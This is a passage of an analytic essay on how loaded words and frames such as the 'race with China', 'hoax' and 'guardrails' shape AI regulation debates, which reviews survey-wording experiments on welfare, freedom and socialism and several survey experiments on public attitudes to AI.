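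| Small Tech | 249 | Other technology companies and venture capital firms |
| Civil society | 9,318 | Everyone else, including individuals, universities, charities, trade associations and banks |
| Discarded | 485 | Comments that the model judged unserious, off-topic or too vague |

"Civil society" here includes JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce as well as the charities and campaign groups the term usually suggests, so the 9,318 comments don't represent a single camp.

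Gemini gave each comment up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed with Gemini on about 99% of the submitter types and 85% of the worldviews. The instructions therefore produced fairly consistent answers, but both models could make the same mistake.

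The instructions contain debatable judgments. They list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but also require the label "national security hawk" for a comment that stresses American leadership in international competition. Allowing two labels reduces the problem, but the number of national security hawks still depends on a rule that others might have written differently.

The most emotive comments fitted the scheme worst. The model discarded one that called AI "a huckster scam" because it offered no policy advice. Another 463 comments received only one worldview. Many of these described training AI on copyrighted work as theft, and some wanted AI development to stop. Excluding such comments would be reasonable in a study of policy proposals, but not in a study of public feeling about AI.

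In the submissions that Carvão and colleagues read closely, companies mostly wrote about American leadership, national security and innovation. Advocacy groups and some academics wrote about civil rights, audits for bias, and ways for people to challenge harmful decisions. But companies differed. IBM and Microsoft stressed trust and transparency but preferred voluntary measures, while Anthropic wanted the government to require tests for national security risks. Venture capital firms used the strongest language. True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments (studies of the harm an automated system might do) a "gut punch to startups".

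The two sides also described pre-emption differently. OpenAI complained of a "patchwork of regulations", and True Ventures of a "50-state AI regulatory morass". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that state legislatures had begun to grapple with fairness. All three were referring to differences in rules between states. "Patchwork" implies these differences are a defect, but a supporter of state laws could call them experimentation.

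Carvão and colleagues overstate when they call the comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". The commenters chose to take part, and people with strong feelings or a commercial interest are more likely to comment.

#### Frequency is not influence

Civil society submitted more comments on the plan than companies did, but the plan, published in July 2025, was titled *Winning the Race*, which is much closer to the companies' language. Trump's order of January 2025, issued before anyone had commented, had already set the goal of sustaining America's "global AI dominance", and Google's submission welcomed that goal. The companies may therefore have persuaded the government, or they may have repeated what they knew it wanted to hear.

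Counting the frames in policy documents cannot show who influenced whom, and the same is true of newspapers and their readers. A rare frame can be decisive if the right official hears it. To test for influence, researchers have to vary what policymakers receive, as Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff did with emails to legislators.

### The "race with China"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples of the race frame. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Democrats use the frame too. In his farewell address, Joe Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Chinese leaders also talk about AI in terms of rivalry. In 2018, Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high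 ground" in core AI technologies.

Companies in both countries are developing more capable AI, and each government wants its own companies to be ahead. Calling this a "race" implies a finish line and a single winner, and makes any delay look like a loss. A safety test then seems harmful before anyone has asked how long it takes or what it might find.

Abiri argues that the case for sacrificing regulation to win the race depends on three assumptions:

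1. A lead in AI will last.
2. Regulation slows developers enough to affect who leads.
3. Being first adds more to national security than lightly regulated development takes away.

The frame of competition with China can also support regulation. Anthropic used it to argue for required tests and for stricter export controls on advanced chips. Export controls are themselves a form of regulation, and they burden the companies that sell the chips.

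#### The case against the assumptions

On the first assumption, Abiri points out that Chinese models have quickly been catching up with American ones. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Ideas spread through published models and through researchers who change jobs, and falling costs make it easier to catch up. This is good evidence that a lead in chatbots is hard to keep, but weaker evidence about AI that helps to build its successors, because a lead of a few months might grow.

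Abiri points out that China also regulates AI, so American companies are not racing against unregulated rivals. Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to submit public chatbots for a security assessment, which delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. Critics of regulation fear this kind of delay. Abiri replies that good design can prevent it, since most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks.

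Abiri also argues that regulation can encourage innovation. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, it cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Some of that difference may reflect the quality of the firms that passed. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. The evidence contradicts the claim that all regulation is a serious handicap, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI rule would be.

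The third assumption is the hardest to test because it depends on forecasts. Abiri expects deregulation to make propaganda and cyberattacks easier at first, then to help more people build biological weapons, and eventually to encourage companies to release systems they can't control. If rivals catch up within months, a country that removed its safeguards would have accepted lasting dangers for a short lead.

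#### The reply from defenders of racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, answered a version of this objection in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. He argues that a country that is behind can do neither.

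This reply is serious because it treats racing as a means to safety. But a country that is six months ahead can slow down for at most six months without losing its lead. No American company will want to slow down if another is close behind it, so the government would need the power to make them all slow down. The reply is therefore a better argument for preparing regulation early than for getting rid of it.

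Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China would neither attack before the United States achieved superintelligence nor refuse American terms afterwards. The plan also requires an American government that cares enough about safety to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

They also question whether China is racing at all. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Both countries are less secretive than the nuclear powers were during their arms race, and the United States has allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to China. Xi's remarks about the high ground are consistent with this, since a government can want a leading AI industry without trying to be first to superintelligence.

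"Race" can mean commercial rivalry or a contest to build superintelligence, and the argument for deregulation may depend on confusing the two. There is plenty of evidence of commercial rivalry, but the urgency comes from the fear that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one. Experiments and polls that vary the wording can test whether the word changes ordinary people's views of regulation.

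### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 show how quickly one speaker's frames can change. On 14 September, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also compared these fears to warnings about climate change and called himself the "Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He said, too, that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that this made the safety debate personal.

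By early November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

"Guardrails" implies a danger that "hoax" denies. Someone can consistently accept guardrails and oppose regulation if "guardrails" means voluntary measures and "regulation" means compulsory ones. But the words alone don't make that distinction, since people often call compulsory rules guardrails too.

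Policy changed less than the language did. In June, three months before the "hoax" posts, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The government would have had little reason to do that if it thought the dangers were imaginary. On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump signed the voluntary accord with technology companies. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These guardrails are voluntary, but they go further than "hoax" would suggest.

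The race frame hardly changed. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September, and in November he accepted guardrails only if America kept up with China. A few quotations selected by reporters cannot show whether his beliefs changed. The September posts were for followers on his own social network and the 19 November remarks were for foreign leaders, so the difference may reflect the audience more than a new view of the risks.

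## What loaded words do in other policy debates

Counting the words in speeches and public comments shows how people argue, but not whether the words change anyone's mind. Survey researchers have tested the effect of wording since about 1940, mostly on subjects such as free speech, welfare and socialism. Replacing a word or two moved answers by more than 40 percentage points in some experiments and not at all in others. The biggest shifts tend to come from words that also change what the question is about.

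### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half of the respondents were asked whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic reports in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them, a gap of 21 percentage points between answers that, taken literally, mean the same thing.

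| Subject (US surveys) | Would "forbid" | Would "not allow" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, published 1941 | 54% | 75% | 21 |
| Speech by a communist, 1989 | 34% | 35% | 1 |
| Marriage between Black and white people, 1989 | 19% | 32% | 13 |

Not allowing something is logically the same as forbidding it, but many people hear the words differently. "Forbid" brings to mind a ban and someone to enforce it, while "allow" can imply approval. A person who dislikes a speech but doesn't want the police to stop it can sensibly answer no to both questions. Frankovic adds that people without strong opinions may be unwilling to endorse either action. On both explanations, the wording could change people's answers without changing their opinions, so the gap is poor evidence that "forbid" persuades anyone.

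The gap is still fairly robust. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) note in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that 36 replications of Rugg's experiment, in ten countries and seven languages, produced the same pattern. Those replications used convenience samples, but an effect that appears in seven languages is unlikely to be a quirk of English. The 1989 result for communists is harder to explain. The words still had different effects that year, since the marriage question produced a 13-point gap. Perhaps people had firmer opinions about communist speakers, but the survey didn't test this.

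### "Welfare" and "the poor"

The General Social Survey asks American adults whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. In 1985, 65% of respondents asked about "assistance to the poor" said it spent too little, compared with 19% of those asked about "welfare". Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* compared this result with other surveys going back to 1968 and found an average difference of 39 points between the two wordings. Pooling many years of the General Social Survey gives a difference of about 44 points.

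The two wordings differ in meaning as well as tone, since one refers to government programmes and the other to people. Smith looked for the associations that made one wording so much less popular. Racial attitudes could not explain the gap, because they were about equally related to answers to both questions. This finding contradicted a popular theory that white Americans heard "welfare" as a code word for Black people.

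Smith thought waste was a better explanation. In most of the surveys, people who opposed more spending on welfare were more likely to say their own taxes were too high. People who opposed more spending on the poor were, if anything, slightly less likely to say so. Food stamps, another programme with a reputation for abuse, were about as unpopular as welfare. The evidence is indirect because the surveys had no question about waste. If Smith is right, a person can favour helping the poor and oppose spending more on welfare without contradiction, just as one can favour education and think a particular school is badly run.

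Smith also looked up "welfare" in nine dictionaries, and none recorded a negative connotation. By then Americans were already talking about "welfare queens".

Welfare is an extreme case, so the welfare experiment is a poor guide to how much wording usually matters. Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, analysed similar experiments on 11 spending issues that the survey had repeated in 1984, 1985 and 1986. Wording consistently affected support on only five: welfare, crime, drugs, big cities and aid to Black Americans. The effect was much larger for welfare than for crime or drugs. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that question frames changed support on two of four issues.

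Rasinski's figures don't fit many researchers' earlier assumption that wording mainly sways people with little education or unstable opinions. In 1984, 18% of college-educated respondents said the country spent too little on "assistance to big cities", compared with 51% for "solving the problems of big cities". Among people who had not finished high school, the figures were 30% and 49%. Political moderates were not especially suggestible either. In 1985, conservatives' support for more spending was 44% for "drug rehabilitation" and 68% for "dealing with drug addiction", while moderates' support was about 65% for both.

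Rasinski concluded that even small changes in wording often change a question's meaning, and so what people think about when they answer. "Law enforcement" may bring to mind traffic tickets and corrupt police officers as well as safety. "Halting the rising crime rate" implies success and presents rising crime as a fact. A respondent who prefers the second phrase may be responding to this difference in meaning rather than to pleasant wording.

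### Adding "freedom" to a question

A better test of emotive meaning changes the word but keeps the facts the same. In 1974 the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. They asked some respondents whether the person "should be allowed to speak" and others whether the person "should be allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 66% with the first wording and 72% with the second.

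Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They used probability samples, in which chance determines who is invited to take part. Adding "the freedom" raised support by 2.8 percentage points in the United States and by between 3.5 and 8 points in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan. It had no significant effect in the other six countries, including Britain and France.

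The effect was larger in countries where more people said that being free was important to them. It also appeared mainly in countries whose national anthems contain "free" or "freedom". Both patterns suggest that a loaded word affects people more when they care about the value it names, though with only 11 countries, other differences between them could explain the patterns. The translations also varied. For instance, the Dutch question referred to a person's "freedom of expression", which sounds more like a legal right.

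These effects are small partly because 79 to 94% of respondents in each country would allow the speech even without the extra words, which left little room for support to grow. The experiment also used "freedom" where it obviously fits. People may not agree that a tax cut or an unregulated data centre counts as "freedom".

### Rewards and punishments

Wording can have more than a small effect even when two descriptions state the same facts. *When Do People Prefer Carrots to Sticks?* (Evers, Inbar and colleagues, 2016) describes policies that move people up or down a waiting list. In one version of an example policy, organ donors who later needed a transplant would get an extra month's credit for time spent waiting. In the other version, non-donors would lose a month. The order of the list is the same either way, but people preferred the version that rewarded donors.

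The preference reversed when a policy concerned something people are obliged to do, with participants preferring to penalise those who failed to do it. Evers and colleagues found this pattern across 13 studies. They tested several other explanations and found that it did not arise because people missed that the outcomes were identical or drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. When the researchers explicitly called a policy a "reward" or a "punishment", the label largely determined how people judged it. People used the loaded word to decide which moral standard to apply, and most people think it is unfair to punish someone for not doing a good deed.

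### Does calling a policy "socialist" hurt it?

"Socialist" is closer to the language of the AI debate than "welfare" is, because politicians use it to attack proposals that already have their own names. In *Viewed from Different Engels?*, Ozer and two colleagues (2021) found that people react strongly to the word itself, but that applying it to a policy does little to change their opinion of the policy.

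In the first of two experiments, in summer 2019, 800 Americans rated their support for Social Security, welfare and free college on a 7-point scale. Half read that these policies were popular in many socialist countries, and half read that they were popular in many capitalist countries. Average support was about 5.3 in both groups. The difference was 0.03 points, and given the margin of error, the socialist description is unlikely to have lowered support by much more than 0.2 points. Even respondents who disliked socialism were no less supportive when they read the socialist version.

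The same people disagreed about what socialism is. Those who liked it tended to rate Sweden, Norway and Denmark as socialist, while those who disliked it tended to give that label to Russia, Venezuela and North Korea. What people took the word to describe seemed to depend on how they felt about it. That is a problem for anyone hoping to use the word against a popular policy, because a voter who hates socialism and likes Social Security can deny that Social Security is socialist.

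In the second experiment, 530 people recruited online read a more hostile text, an invented news article about the failings of the government's Covid-19 stimulus bill that blamed either socialism or capitalism. Among people who favoured socialism, 18% thought the article was fair when it blamed socialism and 82% when it blamed capitalism. Among those who disliked socialism, the figures were 50% and 33%. Approval of the policy hardly changed.

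This second result is weaker than it looks. To measure support for the stimulus bill, the researchers asked whether people approved of the government's response to the coronavirus. Donald Trump was president, and Republicans approved much more than Democrats did. Many respondents were probably judging Trump, and an article about socialism was unlikely to change their minds about him.

A poll published in August 2019 appears to contradict these findings. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the Tarrance Group, a Republican polling firm, interviewed 1,000 people in 30 congressional districts for the American Action Network, a conservative group. Some respondents heard policies such as the Green New Deal described as socialist, and others did not. The label produced "+10 points of net movement toward the conservative view", much of it among Democrats.

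A net movement of 10 points requires only 5% of people to switch sides. For example, if 50% take the liberal side and 40% the conservative side, a 5% switch erases the liberal lead. If each version went to 500 people, the margin of error for a change in the lead on a single question would be about 12 points, so chance alone could produce a shift of 10. An average over several questions would be more reliable, but it is unclear from the newspaper's report whether the figure is an average.

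Even if the shift was real, several differences in design could explain it:

- The poll compared "socialist" with no label, whereas Ozer's team compared it with "capitalist". If both labels put people off, comparing them would hide the damage.
- The Green New Deal was a new proposal in 2019, but Americans had lived with Social Security for more than eighty years.
- The poll attached the word to the policy itself. Ozer's first experiment only said that socialist countries liked the policy.
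- The poll had people choose between a liberal and a conservative view, and a label on one side can tip a close choice without changing how much anyone likes the policy.

Ozer's team defended the comparison with "capitalist" by arguing that the two labels should push people in opposite directions and so produce the largest possible gap. This is plausible for people who like one system and dislike the other, but less so for those who distrust any policy with an ideological label.

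The sponsor also matters, because the American Action Network presented its result as an opportunity for Republicans and would have had little reason to publish a poll showing that the attack failed. Ozer's team had no outside funding and posted its data for others to check. But even the American Action Network did not rely on the word alone. It advised Republican politicians to argue that the policies would harm ordinary voters.

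### Freedom, fairness and stability

FrameWorks Institute's *Claiming Contested Values* (2026) examined how appeals to values affect support for progressive causes. The institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners, began with interviews, in which most people understood freedom as doing what one likes without interference and saw government as getting in the way. The phrase "freedom from domination", which is close to Philip Pettit's account of liberty, made them think of bullies and dictators rather than economic or political systems.

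The institute then ran three online experiments with 3,786, 3,963 and 1,800 American adults. Participants read a message of several paragraphs that combined a value with an issue, such as freedom with the economy, and saw it again halfway through the questions. A control group read no message. The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

Several of the freedom messages made people about 3 to 4 points more confident that society can change its systems. All 12 messages in the first experiment called for progressive reforms, such as stronger unions or access to abortion, in the name of freedom. But Republicans who read them agreed 3.5 to 10.3 points more than other Republicans that the free market works well by itself, and they also agreed more that government should play a limited role. The institute did not want this effect, so it advises campaigners never to use the word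 "freedom" without explaining what they mean by it.

That advice may be sound, but the experiment doesn't show that "freedom" caused the effect. The messages also mentioned unions, racism and abortion, and Republicans may have been reacting against those. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to test the same message without the word. The agreement between the 12 results is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 12 messages were compared with the same control group. If the groups were equal in size, the control group had only about 100 Republicans. If they happened to be unusually sceptical of free markets, all 12 messages would appear to have increased Republicans' support for free markets.

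Later freedom messages put more emphasis on how laws shape the economy and politics, and the unwanted effect disappeared. FrameWorks Institute reports in its methods supplement that one of these messages, about large technology companies, also raised support for enforcing bans on racially biased AI products. Fairness messages worked more consistently, and most produced a rise of about 3 to 6 points in agreement that laws and policies determine how the economy works. A message about stability and the political system increased support for three policies, including a higher minimum wage, by 5 to 8 points. Respondents read a whole argument twice just before answering, so these effects are probably larger than that of a slogan seen once.

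### Three ways a word might change a judgment

One explanation psychologists have proposed for framing effects is that a word makes a consideration easier to recall. Someone hearing about a speech against religion may think first of offended churchgoers, until the word "freedom" brings the speaker's rights to mind. Silber and colleagues found some support for this, because the effect of "freedom" was about 3 points smaller among highly educated people than among others. They suggest that educated respondents had already seen that the question was about free speech and did not need the reminder.

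A word may also change how much weight people give to something they were already thinking about. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley found in 1997 that people had both free speech and public order in mind whichever news report of the Ku Klux Klan rally they saw, but the free-speech report made free speech seem more important. This would explain why "freedom" had more effect in countries that value it highly. It also implies that a word can't add weight to a value its hearer doesn't hold.

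A third explanation is that a loaded word shows which political side the speaker is on. Republicans use "socialist" and "red tape" more often than Democrats do, so listeners can use these words to decide whom to agree with. This can easily backfire, because a Democrat who hears a Republican call a bill socialist may conclude that the bill is good.

If a loaded word works by prompting people to recall certain things, a full description of the policy should remove most of its effect, but the description may make little difference if the word works as a political cue.

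### Rival frames, existing opinions and time

In most framing experiments, people hear only one side of an argument. In a 2004 study, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault added groups that heard both. In one question, they presented government spending on the poor as a chance for poor people to get ahead, as a cause of higher taxes, or as both. People who heard a single frame tended to move in its direction, while those who heard both mostly took the position that matched their existing political values.

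Dennis Chong and James Druckman refined this in 2007 by asking people in advance which arguments they found convincing. Strong arguments usually beat weak ones, even when participants saw the weak ones more often, and equally strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. An insult without a reason behind it would probably count as weak. "Chokehold" may therefore have little effect when an opponent explains what a safety test would prevent, but the claim that "this rule would delay cancer tests by two years" could have a large one.

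Firm opinions also protect people from framing, and experience of an issue tends to make opinions firmer. Frankovic describes how, early in the Iraq war, more Americans told pollsters that the war was worth its costs when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it mentioned "the result of the war". After several years of war, the wording made little or no difference.

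People without firm opinions on a policy may still reject a frame if the policy resembles a familiar one closely enough for them to know which side they are on. Yeung (2022), in *Can Conservatives Be Persuaded?*, tested arguments for universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. One version said it would promote equal opportunity and self-responsibility, and another said it would reduce bureaucracy. Yeung designed both to appeal to American conservatives, who remained strongly opposed. Many had never heard of the policy but still associated it with the Democratic Party, even though the text did not mention parties.

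Framing effects also fade. In experiments that separated opposing messages by days or weeks, Chong and Druckman found that most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. People who formed a judgment as soon as they heard a message were more likely to stick with the first. A survey that measures opinion a minute after people encounter a loaded word captures the effect near its peak, but a campaign can repeat the word for months.

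A 2022 meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing. The average effect on attitudes was medium-sized, which by convention means roughly half a standard deviation, or a little less than one step on a typical 7-point scale. The effect on behaviour was negligible. Yeung quotes their conclusion that politicians "can substantially influence citizens' support" for a policy, at least in the short term.

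Most of the experiments behind this average compared different arguments, which give people different reasons as well as different words. The average is therefore much larger than the effect Silber and colleagues found for adding "freedom" to a question, and it is not a good estimate of what a single loaded word does.

### What this predicts for AI regulation

Most people have probably never thought about whether AI developers should need a licence or whether federal law should override state rules, so their answers should be easier to change than opinions about Social Security. The size of the change will depend on how clearly the question describes the policy. If a pollster asks about "AI red tape" in one version and "AI safeguards" in another, respondents have to guess what the policy is, and the gap could be as wide as the one for welfare. If both versions state that a government agency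 will test the largest models before release, the choice of word should matter much less, perhaps shifting answers by only a few percentage points.

"Totalitarian" will probably work more like "socialist" than like "welfare". People who already distrust the government may find the charge fair, while others may dismiss it and think less of the speaker. Judging by the evidence from Ozer's team, the word is unlikely to reduce support for a popular testing rule by much. It could be more effective against an unfamiliar proposal, such as a register of AI chips, if nobody rebuts the charge.

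Opinions that are easy to change can also become fixed quickly. If one party becomes known for supporting AI regulation, conservatives and liberals may react to the next proposal as Yeung's respondents did to basic income, even if the proposal is new to them and fits their values. Experiments run before that point would overstate how much a change of wording can shift opinion.

Suppose a regulator has a queue of AI models waiting for approval and moves those with independent safety tests ahead of those without. It could describe this as a reward, with faster approval for tested models, or as a penalty, with a delay for untested ones. The research on rewards and punishments suggests that people will prefer the penalty if they think companies have a duty to test their models, and the reward if they see testing as a responsible extra.

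## Survey experiments on AI regulation

Researchers have tried to change people's attitudes to AI with anything from a single word to a whole news article. The longer critical texts moved beliefs about AI itself by 13 to 15% of the answer scale, but support for regulating it rose by only about 3%. Nearly all of these experiments present the technology in a good or bad light without describing the rules, so they provide little evidence about how people respond when a testing law is called a "safeguard" or a "chokehold".

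### A new name for the same system

The smallest change in framing is to the name of the technology. Lawmakers, journalists and researchers use many terms for software that makes decisions about people. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, refers to "automated means" where a newspaper might write "AI". *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the choice of term affects what people think of such software. Most participants were British.

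In the first of two experiments, 397 people each rated one of ten terms without any description of what it referred to. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", harder to control than a "computer program", and more humanlike than most of the alternatives. They also judged whether the technology or a human would be better at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no detectable difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with humans led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human".

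In the second experiment, 622 people read one of two short stories about an employee called Chris. In one, set in a factory, a decision-maker told Chris which machine part to maintain. In the other, set in a call centre, the decision-maker rated his work by analysing the content and tone of his calls. Each story was the same for all its readers except for the name of the decision-maker, which was one of six technical terms or "a manager".

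People considered an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than "artificial intelligence", and trusted both more. Langer and colleagues describe these as overall differences, but their analysis measures them only for the call centre. In the factory, the "sophisticated statistical model" got the worst ratings of the six terms. The terms made no clear difference on a separate seven-question measure of whether people thought the procedure was just. Each of the 14 groups had only about 44 people, so the exact ranking of the terms is not very reliable.

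In the factory story, people trusted "artificial intelligence" and an "algorithm" significantly less than a human manager, but the gap was not significant for a "computer program" or a "robot". Two pollsters who used different terms for the same software could therefore still disagree about whether the public trusts machines with this kind of decision.

None of this shows that "artificial intelligence" has a more negative emotive meaning than "algorithm". The first experiment found that the terms suggest different machines, and it is reasonable to trust a simple, controllable machine more than a complex one. Dafoe and colleagues described the same problem for the label "a democracy". Langer and colleagues also didn't ask about regulation, and the answers are hard to guess, because a person who thinks AI is difficult to control may want strict rules for it or may doubt that any rules would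 work.

Their method would work for testing the term "Super Intelligence" if researchers also asked people what they think the system can do. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether "super" made people enthusiastic or made them imagine a more powerful machine.

### One sentence for or against AI

For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020, drawn from a panel chosen by probability sampling. One group read a sentence saying that AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

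| Sentence | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Praise | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Warning | 2.41 |

The only statistically clear difference was between praise and warning. That gap of 0.18 is 4.5% of the scale. The group that read both sentences ended up in between, as earlier research on rival frames would predict, but its average wasn't clearly different from any of the others. (Bingaman and colleagues also report an overall average of 2.65, which is higher than all four of these figures, so they presumably calculated it in another way.)

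They also varied the pictures. Some participants saw the logo of Apple's assistant Siri and an Amazon smart speaker, some saw friendly robots, and some saw murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Pictures had no clear effect alone, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the praise and saw the household assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the warning and saw the film villains. The gap between the highest and lowest of 16 groups is bound to look large when each has only about 120 people. Still, these are the two combinations in which one would expect the picture to reinforce the sentence most.

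The design probably kept the effects small. Everyone first read a definition of AI that ended by mentioning "computers being able to think for themselves", so even the people who read neither sentence had just read a rather dramatic description. The two sentences were also vague and began with "Some say", which made them easy to dismiss.

Bingaman and colleagues averaged the answers to three questions, on developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether. The answers are only loosely connected with regulation. A ban is a form of regulation, but hardly anyone in Congress proposes to ban all AI. Someone who favours licensing could give the most pro-AI answer to every question.

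### "Fairness", "rights" and "justice"

The methods supplement to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments run between July 2022 and March 2023 with a total of 7,867 American adults. The institute wanted people to see biased AI as a social problem. Participants read a message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions. A control group read nothing.

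Three messages in the second experiment come close to a test of value words. They were about fairness, rights and justice respectively, but shared much of their text. All three opened with what society believes everyone is owed, followed with a complaint that companies put profits first, and ended with a demand for corporate accountability.

Of the three messages, FrameWorks Institute's brief for campaigners recommends only "justice", because it helped people see that biased AI harms communities of colour and people on low incomes. The brief gives no figures for this effect, and the word "justice" may not have caused it. The justice message stated outright that AI was doing disproportionate harm to these communities, while the other two expressed a similar idea less directly, as lost opportunities or violated rights. The survey then asked whether biased AI harms people of colour, so readers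 of the justice message could score higher by repeating what they had just read.

Chance is another possible explanation. The second experiment compared 12 messages with the control group on at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 60 comparisons. Even if none of the messages had any effect, about three in 60 comparisons would probably be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

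In the third experiment, two messages used the same metaphor, that AI "echoes" the society around it. One described that society as biased, and the other as unbalanced, with a few powerful people in control. Compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher after the first message and 6.5% higher after the second. Only the second increase was statistically clear. This is some evidence that resentment of the powerful makes a message more effective. However, the institute compared each message only with the control group, not with the other message, so the second message's advantage could be smaller than it looks.

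The surveys also asked about policies, such as compulsory audits, a right to sue AI companies and a new federal commission to regulate AI. Several of the messages explicitly called for stricter rules, but neither the brief nor the supplement reports whether any message changed support for a policy. The institute advises campaigners, who would have found a large effect useful, so the omission may mean that it found no large effect.

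Some of the policy questions in the first experiment were themselves loaded, asking about plans to "drastically limit" the data that companies collect, to "strictly regulate" the data used for AI, and to impose "severe financial penalties". The institute removed these words from the second survey. If it had shown the two versions to random halves of one sample, it would have directly tested the effect of emotive wording in questions about AI rules.

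#### A definition with a purpose

The institute's main advice is to define AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data" and then add that it has no awareness or consciousness. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21% reported that reading a definition like this had changed their understanding of AI. Focus group participants who had feared that AI would take over seemed reassured and began to talk about human control.

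This is a persuasive definition in Pruś and Aberdein's sense. It steers people away from fear of a takeover and towards concern about bias. The institute is open about this and concedes that the definition omits technical details. Those omissions matter to the argument because a system could find patterns in data, have no consciousness and still do dangerous things that nobody intended. People who lose their fear of AI because of this definition have learned nothing about how likely that is.

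### Two messages about electricity

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave people specific information about AI and reported its effect on support for regulation. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific. One group read that AI could reduce the energy used in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other measures. Another group read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. People answered on scales from −100 to 100.

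| Question | Effect of the favourable message | Effect of the critical message |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good or bad for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise heating and cooling systems that use AI? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the favourable message reduced support for regulation, but the evidence for this is weak. They acknowledge in their results that the 4.2-point drop has a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

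Even that figure is generous, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction and halve the p-value. This is legitimate because they had predicted the direction of each effect before collecting the data, but most researchers use two-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the p-value for the critical message would rise from 0.027 to 0.054, and it would also narrowly miss the limit. Both effects are plausible but not certain.

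The two estimates are also similar in size. Only the effect of critical messages is significant at the 0.05 level, but that isn't enough to conclude that critical messages affect views on regulation and favourable ones don't.

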